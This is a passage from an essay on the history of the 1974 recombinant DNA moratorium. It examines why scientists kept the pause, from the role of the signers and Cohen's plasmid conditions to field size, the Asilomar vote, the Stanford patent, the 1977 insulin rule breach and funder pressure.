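Four of the eleven signers worked at Stanford. The historian Sally Smith Hughes, who interviewed Cohen, mentioned accusations that Stanford wanted to control the field so it could continue its own research, though she could not remember where they came from. An outsider who wrongly thought the pause covered all gene splicing could have read Davis's and Hogness's papers that winter as proof of the accusations. The patent application Stanford filed during the pause would have looked even more suspicious.

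The signers' experience is also hard to separate from their fame. Krimsky, quoted by Grace, writes that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology." Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and Baltimore, Nathans and Berg won theirs within six years. Biologists may have held back because Watson and Berg asked them to, regardless of what either man was doing in his own laboratory. The best evidence that practical experience mattered by itself is that Berg thought it worth redrafting the letter to get Cohen's and Boyer's names, although they were not yet especially eminent.

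### Scientists who did not sign

Signers who paused their experiments were only keeping their own word. We need to look at scientists who did not sign the letter, especially those who disagreed with it, to find out whether practitioners can restrain anyone else.

Some of them heard about the request in person, from people in their own field. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European response, Nathans described the coming recommendations in May 1974 at a workshop on restriction enzymes in Ghent, Belgium, where the audience generally agreed with him. Baltimore did the same about a week later at a meeting on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor. Two Europeans in the audience, Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, hoped to use the technique. With ten other scientists from Western Europe and Israel, they promptly wrote to the European Molecular Biology Organization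 to ask for safety advice and for special laboratories for risky work. They had therefore accepted, weeks before the letter was published, that they needed precautions before they began. But they do not seem to have disagreed with Nathans and Baltimore, so they probably needed little persuading.

Stanley Falkow, a plasmid specialist at the University of Washington, is a harder case. He was with Cohen and Boyer in Honolulu on the evening in 1972 when they planned their first experiment, and he saw that he might use their method to isolate a gene for a bacterial toxin he was studying. "If it works, let me know," he said. Putting such a gene on a new plasmid in a strain of *E. coli* that lacked it would have been a Type 1 experiment. Falkow also had doubts about the first version of the request. He read Cohen's draft of the rival letter and thought it made sense.

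There is no report that Falkow tried the experiment during the pause. He went to the Asilomar conference as a member of the working group on plasmids and came away angry that the organisers had, as he put it, "overlooked a lot of what we had done." He seems to have waited despite having a possible experiment and a grievance. But he may not have been ready to do the experiment in 1974. He may also have had no objection to leaving toxin genes alone, because his quarrel was with a ban on resistance genes that the signers had since narrowed.

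Other critics had less to give up, or at least there is no record that they had Type 1 or Type 2 experiments waiting. In a letter that Krimsky quotes, Irving Crawford complained that the Berg letter and the planned conference were an open invitation to "a burgeoning bureaucracy". Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, voted against the organisers' statement at the end of the Asilomar conference. So did Cohen and Watson, who had both signed the letter in July 1974, so signing it did not guarantee support the following February.

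The National Library of Medicine reports that many scientists protested and that everyone complied. If both are true, many must have complied despite disagreeing. Falkow is the closest to a named example, though his case is uncertain. Signatures from scientists who did the experiments themselves plausibly influenced people like him, but no one has shown that they did.

### Who drew the line

Critics of the episode argue that practitioners are the wrong people to decide what should stop, because they will protect the experiments they most want to do. The signers' treatment of animal DNA looks like an example, since they could have asked for a pause on it and Hogness, Davis, Cohen and Boyer were all working on it. In the DNA Learning Center's recorded interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg says the letter identified a wide variety of experiments that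 could go ahead "without any risk." The letter contains no such list, and the signers wrote that nobody could predict with certainty what animal DNA would do in bacteria.

Baltimore and Roblin each gave a more innocent explanation. Baltimore told Krimsky that the group's arguments about animal DNA were vaguer and more convoluted, and that scientists would accept the letter more readily "if we went weak on those." Roblin recalled a scientific reason. Some members of the group thought that precautions should be based on existing knowledge, and biologists had some idea of how a tumour virus gene might behave in a bacterium but none of how an unknown piece of animal DNA might.

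The order of events also counts against the suspicion, at least for Hogness and Davis. By Cohen's account, Baltimore mentioned only tumour viruses and antibiotic resistance the day after the MIT meeting. Before Hogness and Davis joined, the list of experiments to stop apparently did not include animal DNA, so they probably did not remove it. The tumour virus specialists seem to have widened the restriction on their own subject, since Baltimore spoke of tumour viruses in April and the letter covered all animal viruses. But the request about resistance plasmids became narrower after two people who used them joined the group.

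A more basic complaint is that the signers chose which kind of danger to discuss. Human genetic engineering was already a public issue. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, describes how the magazine Medical World News tried in May 1973 to calm fears of a "Brave New World". When asked to suggest members for Berg's committee, Roblin named Leon Kass and Jonathan Beckwith. Kass was a bioethicist who thought society should not leave the uses of genetic manipulation "to private tastes or to scientists alone." Beckwith had helped isolate a single bacterial gene in 1969 and then warned the public about where such work might lead. Neither signed the letter, which might have been very different if both had been on the committee.

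The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept the same boundary. Baltimore opened the conference by announcing that participants would not discuss human genetic engineering or weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there, and thinks Meselson would have given the others a better understanding of the threat. Krimsky objected that a meeting with such limits could provide only one of the things policymakers needed. Yi lists Krimsky with several later critics, including Hurlbut, who thought the scientists had treated a social and moral question as a technical one.

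Practitioners may also fail to see danger in what they do every day. Berg noticed that scientists trusted their own experiments more than other people's, and Grace cites similar remarks by Watson and Singer. Watson called this "the operative rule among participants" at the Asilomar conference. Singer's remark was milder. She thought that younger scientists were more likely to raise broad social questions, unless they were doing the research themselves.

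Pollack, whose phone call to Berg began the affair, thought that he too would have found a reason not to worry if he had needed the technology. He said that "a shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work." He worked alongside people who used the technology but did not need it himself, so he could "afford to be worried". Grace considers a kinder explanation, that people know more about their own experiments and can see that they are safe. But in that case, she argues, well-informed colleagues should have been able to settle their differences quickly.

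The people who could do the most to maintain a pause were generally not the best at seeing the need for one. Cohen is a partial exception, since he avoided creating new combinations of antibiotic resistance in his own work before anyone asked him to.

Berg and Baltimore answered the complaint about the agenda by saying that they could only have settled a narrow question. Baltimore told Grace that the organisers knew about the wider problems but felt unqualified to answer them for everyone else. Berg compared the Asilomar conference with later meetings on human embryonic stem cells, where participants could not agree on when life begins and talked past one another. If the biologists at Asilomar had tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings, they might have left without any safety rules.

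This justifies keeping the questions apart, but not leaving the others unanswered. The signers asked the NIH to set up a committee on health hazards, and they could also have asked for one on human genetic engineering, with people like Kass on it. They could not have done much more. A biologist who promised not to put a toxin gene into *E. coli* was giving up an experiment he might have done. None of the eleven was known to be building weapons or altering human genes, so if they had promised to do neither, they would have given up nothing and stopped nobody.

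## Did it matter that the field was small?

The signers could commit only their own laboratories, but in 1974 those made up a good part of the field. A small field has fewer laboratories that could break a pause. The field's size also helped, at least at first, because nearly everyone who wanted to use the new method needed a plasmid from Cohen and an enzyme from Boyer.

### How many laboratories could do the work?

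Nobody seems to have counted the laboratories that could do Type 1 or Type 2 experiments when the letter appeared. "There weren't a lot of people who could do these experiments," Cohen recalled in 1995. Betlach, Boyer's technician, went further in *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory* (2002), saying that before the Asilomar conference Boyer's laboratory was "the only place that was doing it." That is an exaggeration, since Cohen and Hogness were both cloning DNA at Stanford. She may have got that impression because other scientists were mailing her their DNA to have it cloned.

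At least eight laboratories in three countries had begun work on recombinant DNA, and signers of the letter ran five of them. Cohen, Boyer, Hogness and Davis all had results with the new method, and Berg's laboratory had joined DNA by the older one. Curtiss had Type 1 experiments under way in Alabama. Noreen and Ken Murray in Britain and Alain Rambach and Pierre Tiollais in France were adapting lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry foreign DNA.

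The true number was higher, because Cohen had been sending out his plasmid since late 1973. The list of recipients he gave Roblin on 5 September 1974 would be the best evidence of the field's size. Others were hoping to start, including Weissmann in Zürich and the Swedish virologist Philipson. Ten to thirty laboratories, most of them American, is a reasonable guess for mid-1974.

The field could grow quickly because the method was not difficult. Cohen later wrote that virtually any laboratory with modest skills in genetics and biochemistry could use it. By 1976 the field was clearly much larger, though there is no reliable figure for how much, and Boyer's laboratory was supplying plasmids to biologists around the world. Companies were slower to start. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) estimates that probably fewer than a dozen were supporting recombinant DNA research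 or had definite plans to begin.

### What they knew about one another

The people in this field had been meeting for years. In the summer of 1971 Berg lectured on his hybrid molecules at a summer school in Erice, Sicily. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people sat up until midnight afterwards, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. In September 1972 about fifty molecular biologists from twelve countries met near Basel to discuss restriction enzymes. They spent an evening on how to use the enzymes to make hybrid DNA and what might go wrong. More meetings followed in New England, Ghent and Cold Spring Harbor. Anyone who went to all these meetings had a good idea of who was planning what.

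News travelled even faster within Stanford, where, Cohen said, "there were no secrets". While Morrow was doing the frog experiment in Cohen's laboratory, he kept his old bench in the biochemistry department, so the biochemists heard the results almost daily. Requests for plasmids also revealed people's plans, as Berg had found to his alarm.

But scientists can know what their rivals are doing and still not trust them. In May 1975 Weissmann told an interviewer he had heard a suspicion in Europe that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop". On this view, the Americans had invented the technique and got the first interesting results, and would probably carry on while they persuaded everyone else to wait. Weissmann did not say he agreed, but a European who did would have had a motive to ignore the letter.

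People in a close community don't necessarily report each other, either. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, apparently used a plasmid called pBR322 after it had been approved but before it had been certified, as NIH rules also required. Betlach had told callers that it was approved, and she thinks some of them took this as permission. The researcher involved was supposed to have destroyed the resulting bacteria, and some people doubted that he had. Betlach knew him well because he was dating her roommate, but she never asked him. When a senior colleague sent round notes to find out what people knew, she didn't reply, because she had only hearsay. If someone had broken the pause, their friends might have kept quiet too.

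### Cohen's plasmid

Cohen was restricting other people's experiments months before the letter. He explained how in *Self-Regulation re*, his memo of 27 August 1974, which he wrote to a colleague who was about to hold discussions in England. For almost a year after he and Boyer had shown that his plasmid, pSC101, could carry foreign DNA into *E. coli*, it was the only carrier known to work. Before sending it to anyone, Cohen wrote, he required a statement agreeing to three conditions:

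- The recipient would not use it to put DNA from tumour viruses, or from viruses that cause human disease, into bacteria.
- The recipient would not use it to create combinations of antibiotic resistance unknown in nature.
- The recipient would not distribute it outside his own laboratory.

The other two conditions depended on the last one because a plasmid copies itself. Each recipient had an unlimited supply and could have passed it on to people who hadn't agreed to the conditions.

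Cohen admitted that his conditions were "somewhat less stringent" than the letter's. They ruled out the experiments that had shocked Berg, but did not cover, for example, toxin genes or animal viruses that cause neither tumours nor human disease. As far as Cohen knew, no recipient had broken the agreement, although he had an "obvious lack of ability to enforce compliance" once he had sent out the plasmid. He pointed out that this was before the letter, when scientists faced much less peer pressure.

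If Cohen was right, a promise to the only supplier was enough to restrain people without any publicity. But he had been sending out the plasmid for less than a year, and he could have learned of a breach only from gossip or a published paper. He also had little reason to look for lapses, because he wanted to show that scientists could be trusted. He feared that newspaper reports about the letter would lead outsiders to impose strict rules, and he urged his colleague to tell the British that scientists had already been regulating themselves. He quoted Lederberg's view that most scientists were "so law abiding and generally so responsive to social sanctions" that they accepted such limits without fuss. He did mention a few possible exceptions.

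Cohen described the arrangement differently in 1995. He said he had not asked anyone to sign a form. He had sent a letter with the plasmid setting out his terms, and had treated accepting the plasmid as agreement. He remembered terms about antibiotic resistance and passing the plasmid on, and did not mention tumour viruses in that passage. The memo is probably more accurate, because he wrote it while he was still sending plasmids out. The difference matters because a scientist who has written a statement has given his word, while one who receives a covering letter may not read it.

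In either case Cohen kept a record of who had the plasmid, partly so he could warn them if a problem arose, but the Berg letter had no equivalent.

Cohen's control over the plasmid had already failed once, before he had sent it to anybody. Morrow told him that Hogness, after Cohen refused to give him the plasmid in 1973, took some from Morrow's refrigerator in the biochemistry department. Hogness only wanted to clone fruit fly genes, and he later told Cohen that he regretted taking it. But if Cohen could not keep the plasmid from a friend at the same university, he could hardly have kept it from a determined stranger who knew one of the recipients.

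### Boyer's enzyme, and the end of the monopoly

EcoRI, the enzyme that made DNA easy to join, could have been a better control point than the plasmid. An enzyme does not copy itself, so a laboratory that used up its supply had to ask for more or learn to make it. Boyer's laboratory extracted EcoRI from bacteria that had caused a patient's urinary infection. The work was slow, and early on Betlach needed a whole day to test six samples. But Boyer gave samples to a laboratory at the NIH and to Morrow at Stanford, among others, apparently without conditions.

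Cohen's monopoly ended in October 1974, less than three months into the pause, when the British and French groups published versions of lambda that could carry foreign DNA. Davis's laboratory published its own in November. Biologists could then have done a Type 2 experiment without asking Cohen for anything. Plasmids still had advantages, and Cohen continued to get many requests.

Boyer's laboratory was also developing better plasmids. One of Betlach's, pMB9, was small and produced many copies in each cell, and she sent it "all over the world" before publishing anything about it. She remembers no restrictions on its use.

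There is no such clear date for EcoRI. By December 1972, Boyer's laboratory had a written procedure for purifying the enzyme, so a laboratory with the right bacteria and enough patience could have made its own before the pause.

Scientists' custom of sharing published materials helped remove these control points. Betlach explained that researchers who publish work on a plasmid are "morally obliged to give it out", and that some journals require it. Cohen therefore had to attach conditions to a plasmid his colleagues expected to receive freely.

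The pause continued for about four months after October 1974, and nobody is known to have broken it then either. Cohen's control of the plasmid can't explain why people held back that winter. His control probably mattered more in the months before the letter, when it kept the riskiest experiments from starting.

Boyer's laboratory also affected other scientists' work because it was cloning DNA for so many of them. Betlach was working with DNA from so many organisms that "it was like the zoo." Then, she said, "We just put them on the shelf." She could not remember when, but thought it was probably before the Asilomar conference. If so, one laboratory's decision delayed experiments for everyone who had sent it DNA, and Boyer gave up more than the histories of the signers record. Betlach did not think the clones were dangerous, though she wasn't sure. She said she would probably have carried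 on, a little uneasily, if there had not been "a lot of fuss about stopping it". Few people have said so plainly that they stopped because others asked them to. The clones that worried her most contained human DNA, which the letter had only asked scientists to treat with caution.

### The arithmetic of a small field

A simple model shows how much the number of laboratories alone might matter. Suppose N laboratories could break a pause, and each has the same chance, p, of doing so in any month, whatever the others do. Each laboratory then has a 1 − p chance of keeping the pause for a month, so the chance that all N keep it for T months is (1 − p)^(NT).

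The table uses a p of 0.1%. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p for biologists in 1974 or for anyone else.

| Laboratories | Length of pause | Chance of no breach | Average number of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 months | 87% | 0.14 |
| 200 | 7 months | 25% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 10 years | 9% | 2.4 |

In this model, having ten times as many laboratories raises the chance that one breaks the pause as much as waiting ten times as long. With 20 laboratories, there is an even chance that none breaks it for nearly three years. With 200, that period falls to three and a half months.

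The formula also shows that a clean record is weak evidence of reliability when the field is small. If p had been 1%, ten times higher, 20 laboratories would still have had about a one in four chance of getting through seven months without a breach. The record becomes really surprising only if p was above about 2%, which would give each laboratory more than a one in five chance of breaking the pause within a year. So the scientists of 1974 may have been very reliable, or fairly unreliable and lucky.

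Laboratories do not decide independently. They read the same letter, go to the same meetings and hear the same rumours, so they tend to be alike in how willing they are to keep the pause. Suppose it is equally likely that no laboratory in a field of 200 would ever cheat or that each has a 0.2% chance of cheating every month. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of seven months without a breach rises from 25% to about 53%. If laboratories share the same attitudes, a pause in a large field is more likely to hold than the simple model implies.

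Other things the model leaves out make a large field look worse. Scientists in a field of 20 know who their rivals are and may have heard them promise to wait, while those in a field of 200 have to worry about people they have never met, so p probably rises with N. The model also gives only the chance of a first breach, but that breach could lead to others once people hear of it, because those still waiting would feel they were being overtaken.

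The laboratories also differed in what they wanted to do, and the risk depends on how many laboratories both can do a forbidden experiment and want to. A group that studied fruit fly genes had little reason to make a toxin plasmid, so adding 180 such groups to the field would have raised the risk much less than the table suggests.

### Could a larger field have done the same?

Martin Rees, a British astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, has argued for years that scientists could not repeat the pause. In a 2006 Guardian article, quoted in Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006), he wrote that the academic community had grown and commercial pressure had intensified competition. He thought that if one country imposed rules alone, its most dynamic researchers and companies would move to a more permissive one. In a later conference paper, *Existential Risks*, he added that research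 had become far more international. He feared that whatever the rules, "anything that can be done will be done, somewhere".

The arithmetic supports Rees's claim about size, but one pause in a small field cannot show what would happen in a large one. Later pauses in larger fields are a better test.

Rees's point about countries is weaker, because the field was already international in 1974. The first alternatives to Cohen's plasmid came from Britain and France, and almost a third of the scientists at the Asilomar conference came from outside the United States. Apart from the Soviet weapons programme, there is no sign that foreign laboratories were less careful than American ones. But most of these foreign scientists belonged to the same professional circles. More than half of the 35 Europeans at the conference were members of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a self-selected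 club of leading scientists. Keeping a pause probably depends more on whether the scientists know each other than on how many countries they come from.

Events in Europe after the conference partly bear out his fear that research would move abroad. EMBO worried that Europe would fall behind. Its executive secretary, John Tooze, said that if Stanford was Mecca, somewhere in Europe ought to be "at least Jerusalem". EMBO pressed for the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic rather than trying to make Europe a refuge from American ones. But it also helped persuade the Americans to relax theirs, so competition between countries led to common rules that were looser.

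Rees is most convincing about money, saying in an interview with the American Academy of Achievement that there was no biotechnology industry at the time of the pause. That is nearly right, though Cohen mentions a company team that published work on joining DNA in 1971. Within a few years Genentech, which Boyer had helped to found, was paying for research in his university laboratory. A company can profit from an experiment without publishing it, and has good reason to hide its plans from rivals. A commercial field is therefore much less open, which makes it harder for people to believe that others are keeping to a pause.

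In the same interview, Rees called enforcing such rules worldwide hopeless, comparing it to enforcing drug or tax laws. But tax laws still raise a great deal of money despite evasion. Whether a few breaches ruin a pause depends on the danger. If one experiment could cause a catastrophe, every laboratory must comply. If the harm grows with the number of experiments, a pause respected by 198 out of 200 laboratories would still prevent most of it.

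Rees thought nuclear weapons were easier to control than gene splicing, because building one takes large, conspicuous facilities that inspectors can monitor, while gene splicing needs only modest equipment. On that view, the number of laboratories matters less than whether anyone can see what they are doing. For a few months in 1974 Cohen had a list of almost everyone who could use the new method, but by November a biologist could join the field without his hearing of it.

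## Did the pause hold because it was short and narrow?

Scientists may have kept to the pause, even after Cohen's plasmid was no longer the only one they could use, because the pause was short and narrow and so required little sacrifice. If so, it is good evidence that scientists will keep a promise when doing so requires little sacrifice, but much weaker evidence that they would if they had to give up a lot.

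### A date to wait for

The pause turned out to be short, but nobody could be sure of that when it began. In the interview that Grace quotes, Watson remembered wondering whether the delay would last six months or several years. But scientists did know that they would meet to debate the matter in early 1975. According to Distillations, Watson had suggested that meeting and saw it as a way to limit the delay.

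On 10 September, less than seven weeks after the letter appeared in *Science*, the organisers met at MIT to plan the conference, and Fredrickson reports that they left with a nearly complete programme. The working groups that would draft recommendations started in November. A biologist tempted to cheat in mid-December could hope for a head start of about ten weeks, if he expected the conference to lift the pause. The possible gain shrank every week, while the risk to his reputation stayed the same. A head start would have been worth much more in a pause with no expected end. Nobody seems to have left a record of reasoning this way, so this is only a plausible account of why the date helped.

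The pause's narrowness probably mattered more than its shortness, because the signers left out the experiments with the clearest commercial value, so nobody had to give up a fortune to keep it. In May 1974 Lederberg had said that cloning animal genes "may completely change the pharmaceutical industry's approach" to making products such as insulin. By Yi's account, Boyer was already considering human insulin as a product that year. The insulin gene comes from animal cells, and the signers advised scientists to be careful about cloning animal genes but did not ask them to stop.

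Keeping the pause did require some sacrifice, though. Distillations reports that Baltimore set aside polio studies in which he would have used the new technique, a detail the other histories of the signers leave out.

### The vote at Asilomar

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records 134 participants and 21 journalists at the meeting. Few participants wanted the pause to continue, but the group disagreed about what should replace it.

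On the second day the working group on plasmids presented a long list of restrictions. Watson called that day for ending the pause and doing without such restrictions. Lederberg worried about the proposals "crystallizing into legislation". Brenner took the opposite side, asking whether anyone believed that even work with bacterial genes carried "absolutely no hazard".

Brenner also championed what he called biological containment, in which researchers would splice genes only into bacteria, plasmids or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not completely new, but it let people discuss resuming work without first agreeing on how dangerous the work was. That night, a group of researchers who used the virus lambda designed a safer version of it on paper.

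The organisers spent the last night of the conference writing a provisional statement. Berg hoped the participants would agree to it without a series of ballots, but Brenner forced a vote by moving to end the pause and let work proceed "with appropriate safeguards". After the motion passed, the participants argued over the remaining sections until the lunch bell rang, and Berg called for a vote on the whole statement.

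The number of people who voted against is uncertain. Fredrickson counted "somewhere about four hands" and identifies three of them as Watson's, Lederberg's and Cohen's, but he adds that Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of Paris later said they had voted no too. Cohen remembered only two hands besides his own, and in the version of his story that Grace quotes, a question mark follows Lederberg's name. Lederberg very probably did vote no, since Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) also names him and Watson as the two who warned that regulating unmeasured risks might bring police into the laboratory.

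None of these three asked for a longer pause. Watson and Lederberg feared heavy rules. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen, and he did not want the organisers to write up a "consensus" afterwards. His concern was reasonable, because the organisers redrafted the statement after the conference, partly in response to written comments, and Grace notes that some participants were unhappy with the changes.

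People who wanted a longer pause had little voice at Asilomar. On the third morning, somebody handed out an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group of scientists whose members included Beckwith. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had more say in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

### Four levels of containment

The final version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of containment.

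| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking cultures up by mouth; access for laboratory staff only | DNA from cold-blooded animals, such as frogs |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, and weakened bacteria and plasmids | Random pieces of DNA from mammals; most work with animal virus DNA |
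| High | Air locks, showers, filtered exhaust air, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Giving the more dangerous human pathogens resistance to further antibiotics |

Scientists were still to defer some experiments entirely: cloning DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose product might cause harm.

The 1974 request continued for toxin genes. Scientists with the right facilities could resume Type 2 experiments and the other Type 1 experiments. But cloning random pieces of mammal DNA, which the pause had allowed, now required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria that nobody had yet made, although the statement said they would be available "in the near future". The working group had proposed a stricter rule, which put these experiments in the highest class.

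The voluntary pause lasted seven months, but Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar agreements that followed were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. Scientists can evidently work under restrictions for nearly four years. They did not do so purely by choice, however, because the NIH adopted the provisional statement the day after the conference as interim rules for the laboratories it funded.

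### Watson's change of mind

Watson had once been among the more cautious scientists. At the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, when Francis Black played down five or ten possible deaths, Watson replied that he could not accept them so easily. He pointed out that the victims might have nothing to do with the experiments and would get none of the fame.

By the time of the Asilomar conference, James Watson thought he had been a "jackass" to sign. He complained there that nobody could even measure the risks, which was true, but he and the other signers had said the same in July 1974. The evidence had hardly changed since then, but he had now waited seven months and faced rules that might keep him waiting longer. He later called the pause "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of.

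Watson, one of the eleven signers, turned completely against the pause in seven months, so biologists who had never liked the request were probably losing patience too. But there is no report that he did any of the deferred experiments. He campaigned to end the pause at the meeting he had proposed for that purpose, which suggests that a promised meeting can give discontented people a way to oppose a pause without breaking it.

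### The patent

Stanford's interest in a patent began before the letter appeared. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's technology licensing, read the New York Times report on the frog experiment in May 1974 and approached several scientists, including Berg and Cohen. According to Yi, Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, but Reimers persuaded him that the university should not leave all the profits to private industry. Cohen submitted a description of the invention on 24 June, about a month before *Science* published the letter, which he had signed.

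Stanford applied for the patent in November, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. It applied then because the first of their papers had come out a year earlier and the deadline to apply was about to pass, so the timing was innocent, though it looks bad. Reimers knew about the possible conflict of interest. In August he had assured the NIH that Stanford would try to prevent misuse of the invention, but he conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

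Colleagues objected to the patent application. Stanford's lawyer asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors on the original papers to sign away any claim to be inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the first plasmid experiment, refused. In January 1975 Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent methods developed mainly with NIH money, and he also wrote to Berg. On 10 February, two weeks before the Asilomar conference, Reimers reported that Stanford biochemists were worried about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They discussed dropping the application. Stanford's legal counsel said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally, and the university went ahead. Helling recalled that he asked Cohen about the patent at the conference and that Cohen refused to discuss it.

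The patent application broke no promise, but it put trust at risk. Few participants at Asilomar seem to have known about it, but by June 1976 it was common knowledge. At a symposium at MIT, some scientists accused Cohen of trying to control research on cloning. He told Reimers afterwards that he would not object if Stanford dropped the application. If the pause had still been in force, biologists would have learned that two of the people asking them to wait stood to be named as the inventors of the technique. This is the best reason to think the pause benefited from being short.

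Commercial development moved quickly once the pause was over. On 31 March 1975 the US patent office initially decided to allow most of the claims on the process. In April 1976 Boyer and a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make drugs with the new technique. Within months it had $100,000 from investors for work on insulin.

### The race for insulin

Genentech had two main rivals, Howard Goodman's laboratory at Boyer's university in San Francisco and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard. Cloning the natural human gene required the highest level of containment, which few laboratories had, so Goodman's group began with the rat gene.

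During this work, the group used the uncertified plasmid pBR322, which Betlach remembered as a muddle over "approved" and "certified". According to Yi, Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, did the experiments between 16 January and 3 March 1977, and the San Francisco scientists discovered on 4 February that they were breaking the NIH's rules. They kept working with the bacteria for nearly four more weeks and showed that one of their clones contained part of the insulin gene. They eventually destroyed the clones, and in May they announced that they had cloned the gene with a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified in April.

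Other scientists doubted that the insulin group could have repeated the work so quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Yi mentions a suspicion that the insulin group had not done the published experiment as described, because it finished only three weeks after the certification. Its university investigated after rumours reached the press, and the breach became public that autumn. Science News published *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* on 1 October 1977, and a report to the NIH followed in January 1978. The affair also raised doubts about whether the university could patent its insulin clones.

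Ullrich's original mistake is easy to forgive, but what happened in the four weeks after 4 February is harder to excuse. A journalist who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory around this time wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." If only a voluntary pause had covered work on the insulin gene in 1977, someone in San Francisco would probably have broken it.

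The breach also affects how much we can infer from the absence of known violations in 1974. The public heard about it nearly eight months after the scientists discovered it, a delay longer than the whole pause. A similar breach in the autumn of 1974 could easily have stayed hidden until after the Asilomar conference. But the insulin story did come out eventually, because too many people knew, and no such story about the pause has emerged in fifty years.

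Goodman's rivals found ways to compete without breaking the rules. Gilbert's group used a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain, where it cloned only rat genes. Boyer had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch, because the strictest rules applied to natural animal DNA, which might carry unknown viral genes. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan." Genentech had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978. Even with a lot of money at stake, people will often obey a narrow restriction if they can reach the same goal another way. The 1974 pause also left alternatives, because someone who wanted to clone genes could choose one that was not on the list.

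### What if the news had been bad?

Grace asks whether the scientists could have extended the pause if the experiments had come to look too dangerous to do at all. There is no direct evidence, because the experiments proved safe. The pause itself produced little new data on whether they were safe.

There are some grounds for optimism. The participants at Asilomar continued to defer experiments with toxin genes, with no end date, although nobody had ever fallen ill from such a gene in a recombinant bacterium. They also tightened the rules for mammal DNA. And an argument could persuade experts to be more cautious. The working group on animal viruses, which wrote its first report in a hurry on the Sunday before the conference, recommended that most experiments go ahead under existing guidelines for tumour viruses. The only dissenter, NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, wanted scientists to wait for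 safer plasmids and viruses. A day later the group issued a new, unanimous report that accepted the need for biological as well as physical containment.

However, the letter had asked scientists to pause until the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, and by February they had not really met either condition. Berg and colleagues admitted in the summary statement that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect higher organisms. The weakened bacteria had not yet been developed. The riskier experiments had to wait for them, so the original condition arguably still applied where it mattered most, but the participants let a good deal of other work resume while they knew hardly more about the dangers than they had in July.

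Grace is doubtful too. Many of the scientists wanted to get back to their experiments and keep outside regulators away, and a significant minority thought nobody should restrict science. She thinks the scientists could have moved particular experiments into a stricter class, but she is not sure they would have stopped if the whole field had looked dangerous and the evidence had been weak.

Graded containment would have been a poor substitute for a pause if the danger had been extreme. Grace illustrates this with organisms that escape from laboratories about once a month and better precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions halve the harm if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay its destruction by about a month.

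Whether bad news would have prolonged the pause probably depends on how clear and specific it was. If a laboratory worker had caught a serious illness from a recombinant bacterium in the winter of 1974, scientists would very likely have kept deferring that kind of experiment, and perhaps many similar ones. A general suspicion that gene splicing was dangerous would not have been enough, because scientists already had that suspicion in February 1975 and still voted overwhelmingly to go back to work.

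## Did funders and the threat of law do the real work?

Nearly every biologist who kept the pause depended on public money, and the agencies that provided it backed the letter. A sceptic could say the pause was voluntary only in name, because scientists knew that their funders wanted them to wait and that politicians might step in if they didn't. The records from 1974 give this view a good deal of support in Britain, some in France, and much less in the United States, where most of the work was done.

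### What American institutions did

The National Academy of Sciences had no control over biologists' grants, and it made its main contribution before the letter came out. Its president, Philip Handler, was determined that the request not look like a private letter from a few scientists to their colleagues. According to Fredrickson, Berg's group agreed in late May 1974 to become a formal committee of the Academy's Assembly of Life Sciences. The draft had dwelt on the signers' own sacrifice, and the Assembly's reviewers also seem to have turned it into a call for all scientists to join in.

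The NIH could have told its grantees to give up Type 1 and Type 2 experiments or lose their grants. It paid for much of the molecular biology in American universities, and it was used to attaching conditions to its money. Since 1966, any institution with NIH support had needed a local board to approve its clinical experiments. In 1974, the government stopped funding research on human fetuses.

There is no sign that pressure from funders was the main reason the pause held. In a letter to Berg of 19 December, the NIH (1974) confirmed that it had endorsed the pause. Ronald Lamont-Havers, the acting director, wrote that the agency had "initiated steps" to make sure its own scientists and contractors complied, and that grantees were "cautioned similarly". Most university biologists with NIH money were grantees, so they received a caution at most. The letter, written five months into the seven-month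 pause, mentioned no penalty. The histories name no American scientist whom the NIH threatened with the loss of a grant.

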